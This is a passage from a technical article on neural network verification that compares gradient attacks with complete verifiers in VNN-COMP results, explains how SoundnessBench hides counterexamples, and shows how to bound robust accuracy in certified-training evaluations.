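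The results of the extended track, which is for benchmarks with less support from participants, don't show how many violations an attack would have found alone, because they include neither SuperSimple nor SobolBox. About 155 of the track's 245 instances are known to be violated. These include all 50 monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu and all 50 properties of a network called Smart Turn. The verifier CORA found 47 of the monotonicity violations, and α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV found all 50.

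### Earlier competitions

The 2021 competition provides attack-only results for two tools: DNNF, which used a PGD attack, and a baseline called randgen, which apparently tried random inputs. Across all benchmarks, the best tools, α,β-CROWN and ERAN, each found 177 violations. DNNF found 55 (31% as many) and randgen found 33 (19% as many).

| 2021 benchmark | randgen | DNNF | Highest count by any tool |
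|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 28 | 41 | 47 |
| Marabou-CIFAR10 | 1 | 2 | 53 |
| CIFAR2020 | 2 | – | 43 |
| MNIST FC | – | 7 | 22 |
| VeriVITAL | – | 1 | 7 |
| NN4Sys | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The scores reveal how the two searches overlapped on ACAS Xu. A counterexample on an instance that simple tests had already settled earned one point instead of ten, and the fastest tool on an instance got two extra points. DNNF was fastest on 12 instances and scored 182 points for its 41 counterexamples. The only combination that fits is

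28 × 1 + 13 × 10 + 12 × 2 = 182.

DNNF therefore found counterexamples on all 28 easy instances, which must be the ones that randgen settled, and on 13 others. Running both searches would have settled no more instances than running DNNF alone.

DNNF's poor result on Marabou-CIFAR10 probably reflects its implementation or settings rather than its attack, PGD. This benchmark tests whether small changes to an image can make a network assign it to one particular wrong class. DNNF found two violations and ERAN found 52. ERAN runs PGD first in its incomplete mode and proved no properties on this benchmark, so PGD may well have produced most of its counterexamples.

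Attacks found 31% as many violations as the best tool in 2021 and 85% as many in 2026, but the difference doesn't measure how much attacks improved, because most of the benchmarks changed and safeNLP alone contributes two thirds of SuperSimple's total. ACAS Xu allows a fairer comparison because both competitions used the same ten properties and a 116-second limit, and the best tools found 47 violations both times.

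| Year | Tool | Search | Share of the 47 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | randgen | Random inputs | 28 (60%) |
| 2021 | DNNF | PGD | 41 (87%) |
| 2026 | SuperSimple | PGD | 38 (81%) |
| 2026 | SobolBox | Sobol points and optimisation | 42 (89%) |

On this benchmark, the newer PGD tool found three fewer violations than the older one. The tools ran on different machines with different settings, so the result doesn't show that PGD got worse, but it doesn't support a large improvement in the basic attack either.

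CGDTest's rank in 2022, fifth of eleven tools, is apparently the best result for a search-only tool, but it can't be converted into a share of violations found. Each benchmark contributes up to 100 points to the overall score, so tools that can handle more benchmarks have an advantage. CGDTest entered all twelve, while PeregriNN and Marabou, which finished just behind it, entered seven and five. It could also have earned points for "holds" answers that it had not proved. Some of that year's image benchmarks contained few violations that a gradient attack could find, because their designers had used such attacks to filter them.

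Of the seven tools in the 2025 competition, only SobolBox searched for violations without attempting proofs, and it finished last. Its success rate on safeNLP was 33% in 2025 and 31% in 2026. NNV had added a simulation-based search by 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues. It reported no violations in 2021 but found 963 in the 2026 regular track. Its proof methods and the benchmarks also changed in those five years, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the added search.

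## Violated instances that attacks miss

SuperSimple's PGD missed 81 known violations on the 2026 benchmarks where it has results, including 45 in SoundnessBench, whose designers hid the counterexamples. Attacks can also fail on networks not designed to resist them. The gradient may be zero or lead the search to the wrong place, the violating region may be tiny, or a layer may have no usable gradient.

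### Flat and misleading gradients

In the unit-square example, an inactive ReLU makes the gradient zero at half of all starting points, so PGD never moves from them. A gradient can also be correct at every step and still lead away from the violation. Suppose a network has 25 inputs between 0 and 1, and its margin is

*m*(*x*) = 14.9 − (|*x*₁ − 0.6| + … + |*x*₂₅ − 0.6|).

Only the corner where every input is 0 violates the property. Its margin is 14.9 − 25 × 0.6 = −0.1. If one input is 1 instead, it contributes 0.4 to the sum rather than 0.6, and the margin is +0.1.

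PGD pushes every input away from 0.6, because that lowers the margin fastest. An input that starts above 0.6 therefore moves to 1 and stays there, so extra steps don't help. PGD finds the violation only if all 25 inputs start below 0.6, which happens with probability 0.6²⁵, or about three in a million. With a thousand restarts, the probability of success is about 0.3%.

Other methods solve this instance easily. One is a search that starts from any corner and flips one input at a time to its opposite limit. Changing an input from 1 to 0 always lowers the margin by 0.2, so this search needs at most 25 successful flips. Bound propagation is faster still. On the range from 0 to 1, |*x* − 0.6| is at most 0.6 − 0.2*x*, so the margin is at least −0.1 + 0.2(*x*₁ + … + *x*₂₅). This bound is lowest where every input is 0, and one forward pass confirms that this point is a counterexample.

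### Very small violating regions

Random sampling misses small violating regions, but PGD can still find them, as the linear example with 3,072 inputs showed. PGD misses a small region when the gradients around it lead the search elsewhere or when its steps are long enough to jump over the region.

SAT ReLU is the extreme case, because its counterexamples are isolated points with no volume.

### Binarised networks

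Binarised networks restrict most of their weights and intermediate values to −1 and +1, which saves memory and energy. They use the sign function, which returns +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. The function is constant on either side of zero and jumps at zero, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined.

The backward pass of a gradient attack multiplies the derivatives of successive layers. If every path from the input to the output passes through a sign function, each product contains a zero, so the whole gradient is zero. Suppose *x* lies between 0 and 1 and the margin is

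*m*(*x*) = sign(0.3 − *x*) + 0.5.

The margin is 1.5 for inputs below 0.3 and −0.5 for inputs above it, so 70% of the inputs violate the property. PGD that starts at 0.1 still never moves. A random sample would have a 70% chance of being a counterexample.

One remedy is the straight-through estimator, which developers use to train binarised networks. The forward pass uses the true sign function, but the backward pass treats its derivative as 1 near zero. In the example, this gives a slope of −1 at *x* = 0.1, so a step of 0.25 moves the input to 0.35, which is a counterexample. The tool still tests each candidate on the unchanged network, so the false derivative can't produce a false "violated" answer.

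The competition's traffic-sign benchmark has three binarised networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the largest has about 1.78 million parameters, all but 2,368 of them binary. The benchmark combines three photographs per network with five perturbation limits, making 45 instances, and allows 480 seconds for each. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one. No tool proved any of the properties, so the other nine instances remain open.

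Zero gradients may be one reason SuperSimple has no results on this benchmark. Random sampling is not an easy substitute for PGD, because the images have between 2,700 and about 12,000 input values. Ladner and colleagues don't record how the three successful tools found their counterexamples. A proof stage can handle a sign function without a gradient by splitting on its two possible values, just as it splits a ReLU into on and off.

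### How SoundnessBench hides its counterexamples

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses networks trained to contain known counterexamples that attacks would miss. If a verifier answers "holds" on one of these instances, the answer is known to be wrong, even if no other tool can refute it. The counterexamples must be hard to find because a verifier whose attack succeeds never reaches the proof stage, which the benchmark is meant to test.

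For each of 26 small networks, they proceeded as follows:

1. Draw 20 random inputs with 10, 25 or 75 values between −1 and 1, and randomly assign each to one of two classes. The allowed region around each input is a box with a perturbation limit ε of 0.2 or 0.5.
2. For ten of the inputs, plant a counterexample near a random corner of the box by changing every value by 98% to 100% of ε.
3. Train the network with a loss that has two parts. One part makes the planted inputs violate the property, and the other removes any violations that PGD can find.
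4. Attack the trained network and keep only the planted instances on which every attack fails.

The other ten inputs have no planted counterexample. They prevent developers from scoring well with a tool that never answers "holds".

If *m* is the margin at a planted input, the first part of the loss is the average over the planted inputs of

max(0, *m* + 0.01).

This loss is zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so it doesn't push the lead any higher. (The printed formula uses the correct class's score at the original input instead of the planted one, which seems to be a mistake, since a counterexample depends on both scores at the same point.) The usual cross-entropy loss would keep increasing the lead, and Zhou and colleagues found that large leads make the counterexamples easier for attacks to find.

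The second part is adversarial training. In each round, PGD searches around all 20 inputs with up to 150 restarts and 150 steps, and the network then learns to classify the perturbed inputs correctly. When PGD reaches a planted counterexample, this part of the loss raises the margin along the path to it. After thousands of rounds, most of the remaining counterexamples have no slope leading to them that PGD can follow.

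The two parts pull against each other, and at first the training didn't settle, because correcting one perturbed input often spoiled another. Zhou and colleagues solved this by training on the perturbed inputs from the last 300 rounds together. They tested both techniques on four settings, with ten planted counterexamples in each network:

| Training method | Average number that stayed hidden |
|---|---|
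| Both techniques | 7.4 |
| Without the limited lead | 0.7 |
| Perturbed inputs from the last 100 rounds | 5.6 |
| Perturbed inputs from the last 10 rounds, or only the current one | 0 |

The final test used PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, or up to five million gradient steps per instance, about 780 times α,β-CROWN's default. Zhou and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The attacks found no counterexample for 206 of the 260 planted instances.

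The surviving counterexamples lie very close to inputs that the network classifies correctly. On one network with 25 inputs, where the box is 1 wide, the largest difference in any coordinate was about 0.00026 on average. A cube that extends this far in every direction fills about 10⁻⁸² of the box. The violating region may be longer in some directions, so its share may be larger, but random sampling is still very unlikely to find it. Testing the exact corners would probably fail too, because the planted input can be up to 0.01 from its corner in each coordinate.

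### What the original study found about verifiers

Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou for up to 100 seconds per instance. Three of the tools gave false "holds" answers:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small patch of an image with its mean. When splitting on ReLUs, both "proved" all nine planted instances on one of these networks.
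- The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" all ten planted instances on a network with a smooth activation function, and 19 of 20 on two vision transformers.

The first error came from auto_LiRPA, the library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. Its code relied on neighbouring patches never overlapping or leaving gaps, and gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. The library's developers fixed it after receiving the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors remained unknown, although its developers suspected the connection to Gurobi, the optimiser also involved in the vision-transformer errors described earlier.

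The verifiers rarely found the planted counterexamples. The published percentages imply that α,β-CROWN found ten of the 206 when it split on ReLUs and seven when it split on inputs. The averages for individual network types can look much better. For instance, α,β-CROWN's 65% on networks with sigmoid activations is the average of its rates on two networks, where it found one out of one and three out of ten.

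A verifier can pass SoundnessBench and still contain serious errors. Zhou and colleagues made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT discard a random share of the new subproblems in each round of splitting. On four networks, neither tool wrongly reported that a property held until it was discarding at least 38% of them. This is probably because the instances are difficult, so even a faulty verifier often times out before it can give a wrong answer.

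### SoundnessBench in the 2026 competition

The 2026 competition used a new version with two networks and 60 instances. Ladner and colleagues list this version as having about 12,000 inputs, compared with 10 to 75 in the original study.

| Tool | Holds | Violated | Incorrect | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 530 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 440 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 210 |
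| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 140 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | −930 |

SuperSimple found none of the known violations, so the counterexamples were hard for its version of PGD to find. α,β-CROWN found the most but came second because it lost 150 points for its one incorrect result.

It is unclear how α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found their counterexamples. Vibecheck's entry lists only proof methods, including mixed-integer linear programming, an exact method that can also find violating inputs. This is only weak evidence that Vibecheck's 39 counterexamples came from proof search, since the entry is short and may leave out an attack stage.

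The evidence on α,β-CROWN is mixed. Its entry also includes mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, and branch-and-bound can produce counterexamples too. But in the original study, α,β-CROWN found between 56% and 67% of the planted counterexamples on one network, depending on the random seed, and Zhou and colleagues attributed this variation to the random starts of its PGD attack. A stronger attack than SuperSimple's could therefore have found some of the 45. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed the benchmark, so it knew what kind of counterexample to look for. Rerunning the tool with `pgd_order` set to `skip` would show how many it finds without the initial attack.

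PyRAT's entry describes no attack, so its counterexamples are better evidence for proof search, but there are only seven. n2v found 14 counterexamples and proved nothing. It has both PGD and exact methods, so either could have found them.

### Known answers of the opposite kind

SoundnessBench can reveal a false "holds", but revealing a false "violated" requires instances on which the property is known to hold. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) present VeriStress-GT, a program that generates such instances along with a mathematical proof of each answer. They tested five verifiers with it and found an implementation bug and several problems with numerical tolerances.

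One of its constructions starts with a layer that is constant over the allowed range. If *x* lies between α and β, then

*t* + ReLU(α − *x*) + ReLU(*x* − β) = *t*,

because both ReLUs are off. Applying this to every input reduces the whole box to a single point, so the rest of the network can be as large and complicated as the designer likes without affecting the answer. The gradient is zero everywhere in the box. In the unit-square example, a zero gradient concealed a violation, but here there is none to find. Zero gradients therefore tell a tool that PGD is useless on an instance, but not which answer is correct.

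Another construction makes the margin concave, meaning that its graph never curves upwards. A concave function on a box takes its lowest value at a corner, so a designer who knows the margin is concave can prove the property by testing every corner. Gradient attacks on such networks can still get stuck in the wrong corner, as in the misleading example with 25 inputs, which also has a concave margin.

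A third construction calculates the exact radius *r*\*, the smallest perturbation at which some wrong class scores as high as the correct one. The property holds for any ε below *r*\*, and it holds only narrowly when ε is close to *r*\*. Troxell and colleagues use this method for properties that hold, but the same calculation could also test attacks. The property is violated when ε is slightly above *r*\*, and gradually increasing ε would show how large it must be before a given attack succeeds.

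Troxell and colleagues concentrate on properties that hold, partly because PGD often finds counterexamples to violated properties quickly. That is true of most ordinary benchmarks, as the competition results show, but not of SoundnessBench.

### Exact solvers compared with PGD

Researchers knew before the first VNN-COMP that exact methods could find counterexamples that gradient attacks missed. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake turned verification into a problem that a general-purpose optimiser can solve exactly. For one MNIST classifier with a perturbation limit of 0.1, their solver found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved the rest robust. Across the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks they tested, it found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack.

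Their method describes each undecided ReLU with a variable *a* that must be 0 or 1. If the ReLU has input *z* between *l* and *u*, with *l* negative and *u* positive, its output *y* must satisfy

*y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *z*, *y* ≤ *u*·*a* and *y* ≤ *z* − *l*·(1 − *a*).

These conditions force *y* to equal *z* when *a* is 1, and to equal 0 when *a* is 0. The rest of the network is linear. The solver searches for the input with the lowest margin by branching on the values of the *a* variables and discarding branches that cannot contain a better solution.

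*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a small image classifier. PGD with 200 iterations and 10 restarts failed to make the classifier mislabel an MNIST digit, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same limit that did.

Later work improved both attacks and verifiers. Ten restarts of 200 steps make 2,000 gradient steps, less than a third of α,β-CROWN's current default limit, and newer attacks adapt their step size or combine several losses. SuperSimple's 2026 results show that the remaining gap can be small on ordinary image classifiers. Verifiers have also become much faster, mainly by running bound propagation and splitting on GPUs, and α,β-CROWN now uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks. But the gap hasn't closed, and SoundnessBench shows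 that training can widen it again.

### How a complete verifier returns a counterexample

Once a complete verifier has fixed every ReLU as on or off, a linear-programming solver can find the input with the lowest margin in the remaining part of the region. If that margin is negative, the input is a counterexample.

The unit-square example has only one ReLU, so there are two cases. If the ReLU is off, the margin is 1 everywhere. If it is on, the margin is 3 − 2*x*₁ − 2*x*₂, and the solver returns (1, 1), where the margin is −1. Solving these two small linear problems is enough to find the violation, which PGD misses from half of its starting points.

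The verifier can often stop much earlier, because the input that minimizes a bound on a partly split problem may already be a counterexample. If it isn't, the verifier continues splitting, which brings the bounds closer to the true margin. Solvers work with small numerical tolerances, so the inputs they return need the same final check as those from an attack.

### What to try when an attack fails

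A tool can try several changes that need little compute before it passes an instance to the proof stage. It should record the gradients, final points and lowest margins from failed runs, because these help to show which change is worth making.

1. **Change the loss.** If runs on the joint margin always pursue the same wrong class, attack the other classes separately. If cross-entropy gives a zero gradient, use the raw scores. If the network contains sign functions, use a straight-through estimator in the backward pass.
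2. **Change the starts.** If the gradient is zero at most starting points, sample first and start from the points with the lowest margins. If the runs end in many different corners with similar positive margins, start from the lowest point of a linear bound. If they jump back and forth, restart from the best point with a much smaller step.
3. **Try a black-box search.** Use Sobol points when there are only a few inputs, and search only among 0 and 1 when the specification requires binary values. For larger boxes, try moving one input or a small group at a time to the opposite limit.
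4. **Leave it to the proof stage.** Pass on the input with the lowest margin and the class that came closest to winning. If the proof stage suggests a new input, run a few gradient steps from there before splitting again.

Each change should have a short time limit, because none of them can succeed if the property holds. In the example with 25 inputs, changing the loss would not help, but the second and third steps would each find the counterexample almost immediately. On instances like those in SoundnessBench, all three may fail, so the tool should keep most of its time for the proof stage.

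## Using the attack stage to measure robustness over a test set

Researchers who train image classifiers usually want to know the robust accuracy over a whole test set, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly everywhere in the allowed region. A verifier settles one instance at a time, so calculating this figure exactly would mean settling thousands of instances, some of which no current verifier can finish. An attack stage settles many of the instances with little computation and gives an upper bound on the robust accuracy.

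### Sorting the images

The usual sequence starts with the cheapest test:

1. Run the network once on every image and set aside those it misclassifies. The original image lies in its own allowed region, so these images already count as not robust.
2. Attack the correctly classified images and set aside those that the attack breaks.
3. Compute fast bounds for the remaining images and record those that the bounds prove robust.
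4. Run a complete verifier on the images still undecided, with a time limit for each.

Every image ends up misclassified, shown vulnerable, proved robust or undecided. If the proofs are sound and the counterexamples pass their checks, then

proved share ≤ robust accuracy ≤ proved share + undecided share.

The lower limit is called the certified accuracy. Many papers also report an adversarial accuracy, the share of images the network still classifies correctly after an attack. This is an upper limit too, but step 4 can lower the limit further by finding counterexamples that the attack missed.

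A stronger attack moves images from "undecided" to "shown vulnerable". This lowers the upper limit on the share of robust images and saves the time the verifier would have spent on those images. Only proofs can raise the lower limit, although a researcher could use the saved time for longer proofs on other images.

### Protocols in certified training

These measurements matter most in certified training, which trains a network so that its robustness is easier for a verifier to prove. The basic method, IBP training, applies interval bound propagation to the whole allowed region. Two newer methods combine interval bounds with attacks. SABR computes the bounds only on a small box around an adversarial example, and MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum of an attack loss and an interval-bound loss.

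*Certified Training* (2022), which introduced SABR, used MN-BaB as its complete verifier. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) retrained eight methods under common conditions and also used MN-BaB, but only on images that two faster bounding methods could not prove robust. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) used α,β-CROWN in its default configuration. It reports that earlier papers in the field used OVAL or MN-BaB, and cites 1,000 seconds per image as a time limit in previous work. The older survey *SoK* (2020) used a much smaller test so that it could compare many verifiers.

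| Source | Attack used for evaluation | Complete verifier | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Training* | PGD, 50 steps and 5 restarts, in a test on 1,000 images | MN-BaB | About 28 hours in total for CIFAR-10 |
| Mao and colleagues | PGD and MN-BaB's branch-and-bound attack; AutoAttack for adversarially trained networks | MN-BaB | 1,000 seconds per image |
| Kaulen and colleagues | α,β-CROWN's default | α,β-CROWN | 1,000 seconds per image; 300 for MNIST and extra architectures |
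| *SoK* | PGD, 100 steps of ε/50 | Various verifiers | 60 seconds per image, 100 images |

The attack steps in the survey add up to 2ε, just enough for a run to cross the box once.

Fast bounds alone are often enough for networks trained with IBP, but not for those trained with the newer methods. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 2/255, CROWN proved 53.21% of the images robust for the IBP network and 57.50% survived the attack, leaving about 4% for a complete verifier to decide. For the MTL-IBP network, the figures were 50.09% and 68.76%, leaving nearly 19%. On the original MTL-IBP network, complete verification had raised the certified accuracy from 51.35% to 63.24%.

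### Working out the range for one network

Ladner and colleagues break down the results of the α,β-CROWN run mentioned earlier, which covered 60,000 robustness questions, with 10,000 test images for each of six networks trained with MTL-IBP. One network, CNN-7, is a seven-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested at 2/255. It classified 83.54% of the images correctly. The verifier proved 66.04% robust and timed out on 6.58%.

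The robust accuracy is therefore at least 66.04% and at most

66.04% + 6.58% = 72.62%.

The remaining correctly classified images must have been shown vulnerable:

83.54% − 66.04% − 6.58% = 10.92%.

The network misclassified 1,646 images. Of the rest, the verifier found counterexamples for 1,092, proved 6,604 robust and left 658 undecided. Some of these counterexamples may have come from branch-and-bound rather than the attack stage.

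At 1,000 seconds each, the 658 timeouts alone took about 183 hours of computation. If a stronger attack could break 200 of the images that timed out, the upper limit would fall from 72.62% to 70.62%, the lower limit would stay at 66.04%, and the verifier would avoid about 56 hours of unsuccessful proof search.

If this attack took ten seconds per image, running it before computing any bounds would add about 20 hours for the 7,262 images that were not shown vulnerable. Running it after the fast bounds would take less time. Running it only on the 658 timeouts would take less than two hours, but the verifier would already have spent the 183 hours by then.

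### A wider network with more timeouts

The same calculation gives a range for each of the six networks. "Wide" networks have more filters in each convolutional layer.

| Network and perturbation limit | Correct | Shown vulnerable | Undecided | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, CNN-7 | 83.54% | 10.92% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 10.76% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
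| CIFAR-10, 8/255, CNN-7 | 57.19% | 20.36% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 21.82% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, CNN-7 | 41.21% | 11.04% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 9.53% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

At 2/255, the wider CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy is 5.76 points lower than CNN-7's, mostly because the verifier timed out on 1,433 images, more than twice as many as for CNN-7. The wider network may not be less robust, since its upper limit on robust accuracy is two points higher and the verifier found slightly fewer vulnerable images.

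The order depends on how many of the undecided images are truly robust. If that share is *p* for both networks, their robust accuracies are equal when

66.04 + 6.58*p* = 60.28 + 14.33*p*,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.74. Above 74%, the wider network is more robust, and below it CNN-7 is. The share may also differ between the networks, so the data don't settle which is better. They do show that the wider network is harder to verify with this tool and time limit, which matters to anyone who needs a proof.

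### Comparing networks by their ranges

Two ranges settle a comparison when they don't overlap. *Certified Training* gives an example for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with MN-BaB supplying both limits:

| Training method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 58.19% | 59.58% |
| COLT | 61.02% | 66.17% |
| SABR | 62.57% | 65.76% |

The SABR network is more robust on these images than the CROWN-IBP network, because its lower limit is above CROWN-IBP's upper limit. Better verifiers could not reverse this result. SABR also has higher certified accuracy than COLT, but either could have the higher robust accuracy.

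The ranges can be extremely narrow. Mao and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 98.26% and an adversarial accuracy of 98.27% for an IBP network on MNIST at a limit of 0.1, a difference of one image in 10,000.

The range between certified and adversarial accuracy can be much wider for adversarially trained networks. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues found that a PGD-trained network kept an accuracy of 72.41% under AutoAttack, but they list its certified accuracy as approximately zero. Their MTL-IBP network has a certified accuracy of 64.41% and an adversarial accuracy of 67.69%. These results don't establish that the PGD-trained network has almost no robustness or that it is more robust than the MTL-IBP network, because its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between approximately zero and 72.41%.

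Even the "approximately zero" is uncertain, because it rests on ten images that MN-BaB could not prove robust within 1,000 seconds each. If the verifier could prove robustness for a quarter of all test images, there would still be a 6% chance of it failing on all ten randomly chosen images.

### How long the verifier needs

A longer time limit can narrow the range from both sides, since the verifier may find either a proof or a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues tested how much this matters for comparing training configurations. They looked for the configurations with the best trade-offs, those that no other configuration beats on both standard and certified accuracy.

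On CIFAR-10, a time limit of 100 seconds identified most of the same configurations as a limit of 1,000 seconds. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the shorter limit reduced total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. TinyImageNet required a limit of 250 seconds, which roughly halved the total time. Longer limits gave higher certified accuracies, so Kaulen and colleagues recommend short limits for choosing configurations and long ones for final results.

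Leaving out the complete verifier is riskier. Across all their benchmarks, rankings by CROWN alone had an average correlation of 0.76 with rankings by complete verification, where 1 means the same order. For the ten MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, it was only 0.33.

### What a paper needs to report

Two certified accuracies can differ because of the networks, the verifiers or the time allowed. The verifier appears to matter in an example from *Certified Training*. The published certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP at 2/255 was 54.0%, based on interval bounds, and MN-BaB raised it to 58.2%. The comparison isn't exact, because the released network's standard accuracy also differed from the published figure.

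A paper should therefore report the verifier and its version, the time limit, and the hardware. For the same CIFAR-10 setting, Kaulen and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on an Nvidia H100, while Mao and colleagues ran MN-BaB on an Nvidia L4. Both allowed 1,000 seconds, but the H100 can do much more computation in that time. Their best-matched MTL-IBP results were 64.54% and 64.41%, a difference of 13 images. Mao and colleagues' network alone had 328 undecided images, so this difference is weak evidence of which network is more robust.

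The attack settings should include the loss, the number and size of the steps, and the number of restarts. Weak attacks can make the upper limit almost meaningless. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand et al., 2024) describes catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against single-step attacks still withstands them but has almost no robustness to PGD. A single-step evaluation would miss this problem.

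Papers should also keep evaluation settings separate from training settings, which are usually weaker. Mao and colleagues trained with three restarts of at most ten steps, a far weaker attack than those they used for evaluation.

The range covers only the images tested, so the number of images matters. If 66% of a random sample is proved robust, the 95% margin of error for new images is about 9 percentage points with 100 images, as in the *SoK* survey, about 4 with the 512 that Deshmukh and colleagues used for Veriphi, and about 1 with 10,000. These margins assume that the researchers didn't use the test images to choose the network's settings. Kaulen and colleagues note that tuning on test images is common in certified training, and their own results were worse when they tuned on separate validation images.

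Finally, a paper should report the share of images left undecided, because standard and certified accuracy don't reveal it. For CNN-7 at 2/255, 17.5% of the images are classified correctly but not proved robust, and the two accuracies don't show how many of these are vulnerable and how many timed out. Readers can calculate every percentage and both limits from four counts: the images misclassified, shown vulnerable, proved robust and left undecided.
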